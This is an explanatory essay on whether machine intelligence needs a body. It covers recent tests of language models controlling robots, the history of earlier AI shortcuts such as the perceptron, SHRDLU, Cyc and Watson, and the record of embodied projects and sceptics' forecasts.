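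Touch may matter less than these results suggest. Benjie Holson, who devised a challenge of household tasks for robots, was surprised to learn on a visit to Physical Intelligence that its robots can turn a key in a lock and spread peanut butter without force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that a person remotely guides the robot through the task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. The robot learns the skill from someone with working hands, even though nobody has written down how hard to press.

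### Slow generalists and fast specialists

When a language model controls a robot, most of the time on a task is spent waiting for the model's next answer. If a task takes 100 movements and the model needs five seconds to choose each one, choosing them all takes more than eight minutes. If the model sends ten movements at a time and still needs five seconds per answer, choosing them takes only 50 seconds. But the model then can't respond to anything unexpected until it has received the results of all ten.

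VLAs avoid most of this delay because they are small. The largest ones in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, whereas a model like Astra is estimated to have trillions. Being smaller, VLAs also hold less general knowledge, and according to Understanding Robots, they can't necessarily plan far ahead or cope with new settings.

Some robotics companies expect to overcome this with more physical data. In August 2026, the company Generalist showed GEN-1.5, a model that could do a new task after one human demonstration. When asked to put a block into a bowl covered by a sheet of paper, the model removed the paper first, although nobody had mentioned it. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, said people had worried that all such flexibility came from the language model inside a robot model, with only a thin layer of movement on top. He thought GEN-1.5 was dispelling that worry.

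The paper trick is poor evidence that GEN-1.5 generalises from its physical experience, though it may well do so in other ways. The day after the announcement, Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5, using direct control, could also get a block into a paper-covered bowl. Opus 5 took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model. Knowing to move the paper therefore doesn't depend on training with large amounts of robot data, but a sixtyfold difference in speed is a good reason to collect such data. Understanding Robots points out that there has been almost no independent evaluation of the leading American robot models, so the public has to rely largely on the companies' own videos.

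### Will language models operate most robots?

Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, thinks they soon could. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares the language model to a puppeteer. His argument is about how widely AI control could spread:

1. Language models already use calculators, search engines and whole computers as tools.
2. A robot with an internet connection can be another tool, as long as its software lets the model read its sensors and send it commands.
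3. The model runs in a data centre and isn't tuned to one kind of robot, so the same model could operate a car or a factory arm.
4. Robots could therefore become intelligent much faster than if engineers had to build a separate model for each type.

Isola concedes that robots controlled by a language model are still much worse than dedicated systems, and that long delays and lower reliability matter most where safety is at stake. He suspects engineers will overcome these limits. Even if they only partly succeed, his argument still holds for jobs where delays are acceptable. Rivière and Denain similarly argue that a household robot several times slower than a person can still be useful if it works while the owner is out.

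The sceptics' best argument comes from Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, who told Understanding Robots that Astra is too slow and doesn't react well enough when its surroundings suddenly change. The model is also far too big to run on a robot, so the robot would need a smaller onboard model in case it lost its connection.

Faster chips will shorten the time a model takes to think, but the distance to the data centre also limits how quickly it can control a robot. At 83 commands a second, each command has to arrive within about 12 milliseconds of the last. A message often takes longer than that to reach a data centre and come back. Balancing a humanoid therefore has to be handled on the robot itself, because even a model that thought instantly would have trouble doing it over an ordinary internet connection.

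That requirement doesn't count against Isola's puppeteer, or against intelligence without a body, because people divide the work in much the same way. Reflexes in the spinal cord pull a hand away from a hot stove before the person feels the pain, and we don't consider the rest of the nervous system unintelligent for reacting too slowly.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who wanted to build intelligence from the bottom up, is more skeptical. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying that language is "not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". The tests mostly support him for grip, balance and quick reactions. But adapting to an unfamiliar task is also a hard problem, and Astra did that better than a model that Ai2 had trained specifically for robots. Brooks could fairly answer that Astra learned from much more than language.

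The two approaches may well combine. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks it entirely possible that a single large model will become good at both reasoning and movement. In Anthropic's study, though, putting a language model in charge of a VLA called MolmoAct usually worsened performance. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement MolmoAct proposed, and on familiar tasks every combination did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview lost points because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

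The same independence from MolmoAct helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, and only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of them. A good supervisor has to detect when the specialist is wrong, but earlier models followed MolmoAct about as often on tasks where it failed as on tasks where it succeeded.

### How much of a body did the models already have?

None of these experiments gives a body to a system that has never had anything like one. The models had been trained on vast numbers of images, and may have been trained on robot data too. The engineers who tested the Corolla thought it very unlikely that any laboratory had trained its models to drive a real car, but OpenAI employs robotics staff and hasn't published what Astra was trained on. The laboratories also have a motive to include robot data, since they are aiming for general-purpose robotics by 2028, according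 to Robocurve's profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator.

Ready-made controllers are a more serious problem for interpreting the result. The humanoid that walked through Artificial Analysis's warehouse had a controller to keep it upright, and the four-legged robots in Anthropic's navigation tests had one already trained to walk, so the language models didn't have to handle motor control themselves. This supports a division of labour in which reasoning comes first and someone else supplies the controller, but it doesn't show that the reasoning could have produced the controller. The controllers that language models trained for themselves are better evidence on that question, and so far they have worked on four-legged robots but failed on two-legged ones.

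Simulation removes some of the difficulties of controlling a real robot. Anthropic's researchers could pause the simulation, which is impossible when a real robot is falling over. Friction and contact are also hard to simulate. Understanding Robots describes a robot from Fauna Robotics that walked well on almost every surface until it tripped on an unusually rough carpet. Success in a simulated warehouse is therefore weaker evidence than success at standing up real bottles, even though the bottle test had only ten attempts with each set of controls.

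Despite these complications, the results are hard to reconcile with the strongest developmental claim, that a system must learn through a body before it can understand the physical world. Astra worked out where a gripper should go, and Opus 5 dealt with a real covered bowl. As far as anyone outside the laboratories knows, both learned mostly from records and computer work. The results don't rule out a weaker claim, that early experience in a body would have made the models better at tracking their own position or handling fragile things. To test that claim, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with a body from the start and one given a body only at the end of training, and then have both control the same robot.

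## Which earlier shortcuts to machine intelligence failed, and why?

Language models are the latest of many attempts to build a thinking machine without first building something like an animal. Several earlier attempts also started with impressive demonstrations and confident forecasts, but then stalled.

Earlier shortcuts failed for different reasons. Some were based on a wrong idea, while for others the idea was right but nobody yet had the data or computing power to make it work. Some programs did very well in a *closed domain*, where the rules and relevant facts are fixed in advance, but failed outside it. The reason for a failure matters because faster computers can make a shortcut work only if the idea behind it was right.

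### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which requested funding for a two-month, ten-person workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The proposal started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If so, engineers could program intelligence directly, and the machine wouldn't need to develop it as a child does.

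The workshop's organisers expected "a significant advance" in one summer on one or more problems, such as using language or forming concepts. They did not promise to solve AI, as popular accounts often claim, but even their actual goal was too hopeful. Fifty years later, John McCarthy said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the group had thought, according to Muehlhauser's (2016) review of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project.

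The organisers also thought that the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs rather than of computing power. For neural networks, computing power was a very large obstacle. Writing the programs was also harder than expected, because programmers had to specify how a task was done, and people often can't describe what their own minds do. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, quotes two MIT researchers who pointed out that when someone picks out a pattern, the basis for it is often "unknown even to himself". The conjecture may be true in principle, but today's models learned to recognise objects and write sentences without anyone first describing how people do it.

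### The General Problem Solver

Around 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw developed the General Problem Solver, a program meant to apply one method to many kinds of problem. They hoped to separate the skill of solving problems from knowledge of any particular subject.

The method was *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the current situation with the goal, finds a difference, and applies an operation that reduces it. Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, illustrate this with simple algebra. Suppose the problem is 5x + 2 = 3x + 10, and the goal is an equation with only x on the left and only a number on the right:

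1. There is an unwanted 3x on the right. Subtracting 3x from both sides gives 2x + 2 = 10.
2. There is an unwanted 2 on the left. Subtracting 2 from both sides gives 2x = 8.
3. There is an unwanted 2 in front of the x. Dividing both sides by 2 gives x = 4.

Here each difference points to a single operation, so the program never takes a wrong turn. In most problems, several operations look promising and the program has to try them. If it has *B* options at each step and looks *D* steps ahead, then

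number of paths = B^D

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. Looking ahead ten moves, five by each player, means considering 30^10 sequences, or about 590 trillion. A computer that checked a million a second would need almost 19 years, and one 30 times faster could look only one move further in the same time.

Means-ends analysis makes *B* smaller, but Newell and Simon acknowledged that this usually just postpones the explosion. They noted that chess grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches, while some programs searched a million or more. The grandmasters could ignore most moves because of their extensive knowledge of chess, which a general method couldn't supply.

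People also had to set up each problem for the program by specifying the possible situations, the possible operations, and which differences each operation would reduce. Once someone has done that for a real problem, such as a failing business, much of the thinking is done. In 1975, researchers still didn't know how a system could do this itself. Ohlsson concludes in *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012) that Newell and Simon's attempt to find general strategies failed. Search remains useful, but the idea that a general method could largely replace knowledge was wrong.

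### Simon's forecasts

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk in Pittsburgh that he and Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

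- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, suggests a 1996 proof about Robbins algebras as the closest match, although a person had posed that problem in the 1930s. The AI proofs of 2026 are a much clearer match.
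- Critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. It is hard to say when this happened, because critics don't vote.
- Most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. They still don't.

The chess prediction failed mainly for lack of computing power. By 1975, Newell and Simon thought brute-force search had become a much less promising way to play good chess, yet Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, with help from grandmasters' knowledge. But the victory showed less progress toward general intelligence than the pioneers had expected, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. Muehlhauser quotes a later account of their belief that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect.

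In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again.

Simon's most famous forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to a 1960 paper. Simon went on to say, in a part writers tend to leave out, that people would keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs that involve handling rough and varied surroundings, some other kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) quotes another passage from the 1960 paper, in which he lists the flexible use of senses, hands and legs among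 people's remaining strengths. His deadline was wrong by decades, but 28 years before Moravec published his paradox, Simon expected manual work to stay with people.

### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted machines to learn to recognise patterns without anyone having to specify them. Rosenblatt (1958) announced the *perceptron*, a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

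In the perceptron, light sensors connected at random to a layer of "association units", which fed the units that gave the answer. Each time an association unit was active, its influence on later answers grew. Rosenblatt calculated that a small perceptron shown 100 squares and 100 circles, with an experimenter supplying the right responses, would classify new ones correctly 85% of the time. He expected a modified version to sort its inputs into meaningful classes by itself.

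The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, Rosenblatt's sponsor, expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. That prediction is often attributed to Rosenblatt himself, and he did make a similar one. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as saying it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. In his own article, he was more careful and told readers not to expect practical applications in the immediate future. Rosenblatt (1962) later complained that the press had behaved like "happy bloodhounds".

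The perceptron's best-known weakness involves *exclusive-or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with adjustable weights *w₁* and *w₂*, and fires when the weighted total is greater than a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Both inputs off, so it must not fire: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on, so it must fire: w₁ > t
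- Only the second on, so it must fire: w₂ > t
- Both on, so it must not fire: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so w₁ + w₂ > *t*. That contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works, however long the training.

An extra layer solves the problem. One unit fires if at least one input is on, another fires only if both are on, and the output unit fires when the first unit fires and the second does not.

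Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Rosenblatt's machines already had a layer of association units, and one of these might happen to respond to the combination of inputs needed for exclusive-or. Popular accounts often reduce the book to that problem and overlook the existing layer. Minsky and Papert showed that such chance connections aren't enough for some larger patterns. For example, a perceptron can tell whether an odd number of points in an image are lit only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. Rosenblatt's group was also studying networks with more layers, and a 1963 report he edited includes work on four-layer perceptrons.

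They lacked a good way to train the inner layers. *Backpropagation*, which became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, starts from the error in the output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed. It then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

Even then, it was another 26 years before neural networks became the dominant method in computer vision. The 2012 breakthrough required 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics chips, although most of the ideas dated from the 1980s, as Narayanan notes in AI as Normal Technology. Rosenblatt had simulated his perceptrons on an IBM 704, which was about 2.9 million times slower than a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone, according to Muehlhauser.

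Learning from examples was a good idea, but researchers lacked the means to use it until much later. Although supporters of any failed approach can make that claim, it is convincing here because networks descended from the perceptron eventually worked.

### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

By about 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT had written SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of coloured blocks with its user and moved the blocks with a simulated arm. If a user typed a request for a block with something on top of it, the program cleared the top first. SHRDLU could usually work out what the word "it" referred to, ask for clarification, and explain an action by looking up the goal that had led to it.

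SHRDLU treated the meaning of a word as a procedure. "Pick up" was a set of steps for the arm, and "red block" was a way to search the table. This skipped the years a child spends learning what words refer to, and it looked like real understanding. Researchers at MIT hoped to get a program working in a small world and then enlarge that world.

Winograd set no date for this, but Minsky, who worked at the same laboratory, had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt a more famous and more extreme forecast, attributed to Minsky in a 1970 *Life* magazine article, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, the article misnamed Alan Turing as "Ronald", and a colleague accused the journalist of inventing other quotations.

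The approach that worked in SHRDLU's small world did not extend to larger ones. SHRDLU's blocks came in a few shapes, each had an exact position, and almost nothing happened unless the arm made it happen. The program could therefore look up everything relevant to a request. Nobody can list everything that might be relevant in a kitchen, where milk goes off and a knife can be a tool or a danger. One student who returned to the MIT laboratory in the late 1970s, quoted by Muehlhauser, recalled that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that." Winograd later co-wrote a book criticising the approach.

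### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers concluded that programs needed more knowledge rather than better general methods. An *expert system* contains hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers collect by interviewing specialists. A system that prepares computer orders might use the rule "if the order includes a disk drive and no cable to connect it, add a cable". Each conclusion can trigger further rules.

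This worked well enough to make money. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook's estimates that R1, a system for configuring computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation $40 million a year by 1986, and that DuPont was saving $10 million a year with about 100 systems. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Muehlhauser finds that most of the excitement in this period was about narrow commercial tools, although histories often describe it as another boom in predictions of human-level AI. Forecasts for these tools were still bold. A 1984 article in *Fortune* described hopes for a diagnostic system "superior to any doctor", which the magazine considered a fantasy. That year, worried AI researchers held a panel on the danger of an "AI winter", a collapse in support if the field disappointed people.

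MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend treatments for infections, performed well within its narrow domain but could not detect when a case fell outside it. In one test, independent specialists rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, a higher share than for any of the five Stanford specialists who prescribed for the same cases. But McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that, for a patient with cholera bacteria, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The patient would probably die of dehydration before the bacteria were gone. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs, but none that accounted for a patient dying before the treatment finished.

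Japan's Fifth Generation project was much more ambitious. Japan announced it in 1981, and a description quoted by Muehlhauser calls it a ten-year plan "to build intelligent computers". Its planners wanted machines that could converse, translate and reason. They chose *logic programming*, in which a person states facts and rules and the computer, rather than a programmer, works out the steps. Given a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find everyone's grandparents. They planned to build new hardware that would do this on many processors at once.

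Japan's government spent more than ¥54 billion, about $400 million, on the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project between 1982 and 1992. The researchers built working parallel machines and the software to run on them, but ordinary commercial computers were improving quickly and few companies wanted the specialised ones. In 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone.

Making logic faster left the main problem unsolved. If a search has ten options at each step, a thousand processors working perfectly together can look only three steps further than one. A logic machine can also draw conclusions only from the facts and rules people have entered, so a faster one reaches the limits of that knowledge sooner. The bet on many processors was sound, and modern AI depends on them, but it uses them to learn from data instead of applying rules that people wrote.

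### Cyc

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems failed because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge into a computer by hand, at a US research consortium formed in response to the Fifth Generation. The staff wrote down facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. They used a formal language so that the program could reason with these facts.

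In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He hoped it would then contain enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Businesses and government agencies used it, but it never came close to reaching general intelligence by reading.

One of Lenat's anecdotes shows why the job of encoding common sense kept growing. Cyc contained an assertion that people have no electrical parts. When it processed a description of a man shaving with an electric razor, it generated a query about whether he was still a person while shaving. Someone could add a rule that holding a tool doesn't make it part of you, but that wouldn't cover a man with a pacemaker. Most common-sense rules have exceptions like this, and people don't notice them until a program gets one wrong.

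Lenat was right that machines lacked common sense but wrong about how to supply it. In a 2023 paper with the psychologist Gary Marcus, he argued that Cyc still had an advantage over language models because a person could inspect every step of its reasoning. That is a good reason to combine Cyc's approach with language models, but it isn't evidence that people could ever have finished entering common sense by hand.

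Meanwhile, much of the missing knowledge turned out to be available in ordinary text. Sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" can test for this knowledge. Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase, although the grammar stays the same. In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such pairs. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after SHRDLU's creator, Terry Winograd, who had given a similar example. In the first competition, in 2016, the best program got 58% right. By 2019, a language model had scored 90%, close to human performance.

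Some of that improvement came from shallow associations between words. When the same researchers made a larger test and removed items that gave the answer away, their model scored 79% and people scored 94%. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on that version in 2023. Nobody had given these models a rule about suitcases, but they learned what they needed from text written by people who had packed suitcases.

### Watson

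IBM's Watson already had about 200 million pages of text in February 2011, when it beat the two most successful champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. For each clue, it searched these pages for possible answers, scored the evidence for each answer using hundreds of separate methods, and combined the scores into a confidence level. It pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough.

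IBM then promoted Watson as a medical adviser that could keep up with more research than any doctor. According to Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021), the consultancy McKinsey, swayed by IBM's claims, predicted that nurses would become 30–50% more productive and that rich countries would save up to 2% of GDP on health care. In 2019 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* concluded that Watson had "overpromised and underdelivered".

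The most prominent failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which spent about $62 million on a Watson system for cancer treatment and shelved it before it entered regular use. A university audit found that the system didn't work with the hospital's new electronic records. The audit didn't assess Watson's medical ability, and poor management deserves some of the blame.

But medicine is also a very different task from a quiz. A *Jeopardy!* clue contains everything a contestant needs and has one short answer, which is nearly always the title of a Wikipedia article. A patient's records may be incomplete or contradictory, several treatments may be reasonable, and it can take years to find out which was best. "AI as Normal Technology" groups Watson with other reasoning systems that failed outside narrow demonstrations.

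A hint of the problem had appeared during the quiz. In the category "U.S. Cities", a clue described a city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. Watson answered Toronto and signalled very low confidence, but a child who knew that Toronto is in Canada would have ruled it out.

### Would a body have helped?

None of these systems had a physical body, as people who think intelligence needs one can point out. But the lack of a body explains some of the failures much better than others.

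| Shortcut | What its builders hoped to avoid | Main reason it fell short | Would a body have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver | Learning each subject separately | Wrong idea: general methods can't replace knowledge | Probably not |
| Perceptron | Specifying patterns by hand | Right idea, but without a way to train more layers, enough data or fast computers | No |
| SHRDLU | Learning language through years of experience | Success in a closed domain | It already had a simulated one |
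| Expert systems | A specialist's long training | Success in a closed domain | Perhaps, by supplying common sense |
| Fifth Generation | Spelling out each step of a program | Wrong idea: faster logic doesn't supply knowledge | No |
| Cyc | Learning common sense by living | Wrong idea: people can't enter it all by hand | Perhaps, but text supplied much of it instead |
| Watson | Years of medical study and practice | Success in a closed domain | Probably not |

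The proof that a single-layer perceptron can't compute exclusive-or also holds for one that controls a robot. A body would have made the General Problem Solver's search harder, because a robot usually has more possible actions at each step than a logic puzzle does. Brooks's robots avoided this problem by reacting to their surroundings instead of searching, but they couldn't solve equations.

SHRDLU is an awkward case for both sides. It had a body under the broader definition of embodiment, since it acted on a simulated world and could refer to the results. It still failed outside that world, so having some kind of body isn't enough for general intelligence. But its arm never slipped, its blocks never rolled away, and it learned nothing from moving them, so it got none of the correction that Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential.

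The best evidence that machine intelligence needs a body is that the earlier systems lacked common sense. A child knows without being told that a razor isn't part of the person holding it. At the end of the 1980s, after expert systems and while Cyc was being built, it was reasonable to suspect that a machine could learn such things only by living among objects and people. Language models have since learned a good deal of common sense from text, so at least that part didn't strictly require a body.

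Text wasn't enough by itself, however. Watson had 200 million pages of text and still answered "Toronto" when asked for an American city. Language models had far more text and also learned from it, whereas Watson looked up passages and scored them with methods that engineers had mostly designed for answering questions. Learning on that scale required neural networks descended from Rosenblatt's perceptron and computers that nobody had in 1984.

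A robot with a similarly powerful learning method might also have acquired common sense, perhaps from less data. Nobody in the 1980s could have tested this fairly, because robots then learned very little from what they did.

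## Did routes through the body or brain, or the sceptics' forecasts, do better?

Some researchers stayed much closer to biology, by building a humanlike body or copying the brain. They missed their targets too. Many sceptics also wrongly predicted that machines would never manage a particular task without a body or some new principle.

### Cog's artificial infancy

Rodney Brooks gave the bodily route its most direct test. From about 1993 to 2003, his group at MIT built and taught Cog, a robot with a head, a torso and two arms but no legs. Its cameras moved like eyes, and its arms gave way when pushed. Brooks wanted Cog to learn from objects and people much as an infant does, building each new ability on earlier ones.

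His students got Cog to follow moving things with its eyes, point at what it saw, turn a crank and play with a Slinky. Late in the project, they had it poke objects to find out where one ended and the next began. Acting on the objects made them easier to perceive. A cup can be hard to tell from a patterned tablecloth in a still picture, but when Cog pushed the cup, only the cup moved.

But the abilities never built on one another as Brooks had planned. His students designed most of them separately and had no learning method general enough to take a robot from poking a cup to understanding what cups are for. In 2001 Brooks considered several possible explanations for why robots and simulated creatures were still so much less capable than living things. A few settings might be wrong, the models might be too simple, the computers might be too slow, or biology might involve something nobody had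 yet imagined.

Cog is poor evidence that bodies don't help, because it lacked the computing power and learning methods that neural networks also lacked at the time. It shows that a humanlike body and a plan for development aren't enough. Brooks had far more success with simpler machines. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, he reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says a slide he kept from a 1998 talk about humanoids is pretty much the sales pitch that humanoid companies use today.

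### A brain on a supercomputer

An exact copy of a brain should be intelligent even if nobody understands why. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

Markram's group measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of neurons in slices of rat brain. The researchers used these measurements to work out rules for how neurons connect, then applied the rules to fill in the connections they hadn't measured. In 2015 they published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a tiny piece of rat cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 2.8 million times as many.

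By then the European Union was funding the Human Brain Project, which Markram had helped to found, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 that criticised its narrow aims and its management, and Markram soon lost his leading role. The project spent about €600 million and ended in September 2023 without producing a simulated human brain. It did leave detailed brain atlases, computers with brain-inspired chips, models meant to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start, and a shared research platform called EBRAINS.

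Faster computers alone would not have made the forecast come true. Nobody had measured the strengths of the human brain's roughly 100 trillion connections or knew how much detail a simulation could safely leave out. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of one nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but they still can't reproduce all of its behaviour from the diagram. A simulated newborn's brain would also have needed years of experience from somewhere.

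### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are embodied too, and Piper (2020), in *In the age of AI advances, self-driving cars turned out to be*, recalls earlier forecasts of their arrival. In 2015 the *Guardian* predicted that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers in 2020, and in 2016 *Business Insider* forecast 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have them by 2018, and then by 2020.

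Brooks keeps a list of 20 such forecasts that executives made around 2017. Eighteen had come due by January 2026, and by his count none had come true. His standard is strict, because he doesn't call a car driverless if it relies on remote human help.

Waymo, the leading company, combines cameras, radar and laser sensors with detailed maps and software trained to recognise other road users and predict their movements. It was providing 500,000 trips a week in May 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026), and in November it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 270 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had.

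Unusual situations still cause trouble for Waymo's cars. On 11 November California barred the company from freeways after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. On 20 November it announced a recall over closed lanes while still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists earlier problems with flooded streets and stopped school buses.

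At 500,000 trips a week, a one-in-a-million event happens about every two weeks. Engineers can't prepare a car for every such event, and people often get through them by understanding the situation. Waymo's cars sometimes send a question to a person instead. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked junctions.

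The forecasters therefore expected the service, which now exists, several years too early, and they were wrong about how independent it would be. Waymo's cars have driven far more miles than any human driver, but this practice in a body didn't by itself teach them to understand a closed road as well as a learner driver does.

### Barriers that fell

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that human intelligence depends on a body and on a sense of the whole situation that no set of rules can capture. In his account, a good chess player sees which part of the board matters instead of counting out moves. In 1965 he noted that no program could play even amateur chess, but two years later he lost to a program called Mac Hack.

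Dreyfus later said, fairly, that he had only been describing the programs of the day. He also described human chess players well, but Deep Blue won by brute-force search, so the way people do a task turned out to be a bad guide to what the task requires. His predictions about common sense were much better, as rule-based programs stalled there roughly as he expected.

Dreyfus also linked pattern recognition to bodily skill. Before 2012, programs that labelled photographs relied heavily on methods researchers had devised to find edges, shapes and shading. That year a neural network won the field's main contest, getting about 15% of the pictures wrong, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

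The network had no body, but its design drew partly on biology. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* traces this influence to studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys, which inspired an early network that could recognise the same shape anywhere in an image. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, so they have to keep moving their eyes. The network didn't need an equivalent movement because it processed the whole image at the same resolution.

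Yann LeCun said in a January 2022 interview that language models would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it, such as a book. He said that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

Although a defender of LeCun could say that the models had read people discussing his example, text also contains many descriptions of drinks spilling on trains and people carrying plates on trays. A model can combine these without reading a sentence about books and tables. LeCun was probably right that hardly anyone writes the rule down, but he wrongly assumed that a model could learn only what someone had stated.

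The most recent surprise came from robots. In September 2025, Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, including washing windows and using a dog-waste bag. Instead of force sensors, the company's robots used a wrist camera, close enough to show how the rubber fingers and the object bent, to estimate the force.

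This result weakens the argument that machines need every sense that people use, but it isn't evidence for doing without a body, since robots did the work. Holson cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. But he warned that a different table, lighting or sock might make the same robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

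### Barriers that still stand

Brooks used Holson's challenges in September 2025 to show how far robots were from human dexterity. He concedes that language models surprised him by doing so well without the grounding in experience that everyone had expected them to need. But he thinks hands are different:

1. Machines learned speech, images and language from data that engineers had already organised well. Telephone engineers knew which parts of a voice a listener needs, cameras preserve what a viewer needs, and writing preserves what a reader needs.
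2. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.
4. So robots that learn mainly from videos of hands won't become as dexterous as people.

To support the third premise, Brooks describes a woman who took seven seconds to pick up and light a match. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long. This is strong evidence about how people use their hands, but she did light the match, and Physical Intelligence's success with cameras suggests that a machine can get some of the same information by sight. Brooks's case is stronger for tasks where the fingers are out of sight, such as finding keys in a pocket.

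Brooks's prediction is also about robots that customers can rely on, not demonstrations. He expects the dexterity of such robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In mid-2026 he added that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around an ordinary home with its steps and clutter, and that none could reliably help an elderly person out of bed or onto a toilet. The humanoid that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen that September came somewhat closer to getting around a home, but it worked in only one room.

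Brooks deserves more attention than most sceptics because he has put dates on his predictions and scored them every year since 2018, though he does the scoring himself. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo offered something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, but he didn't count it because people were helping the cars remotely. Many of his predictions also take the form "no earlier than", so they are correct even if the event never happens.

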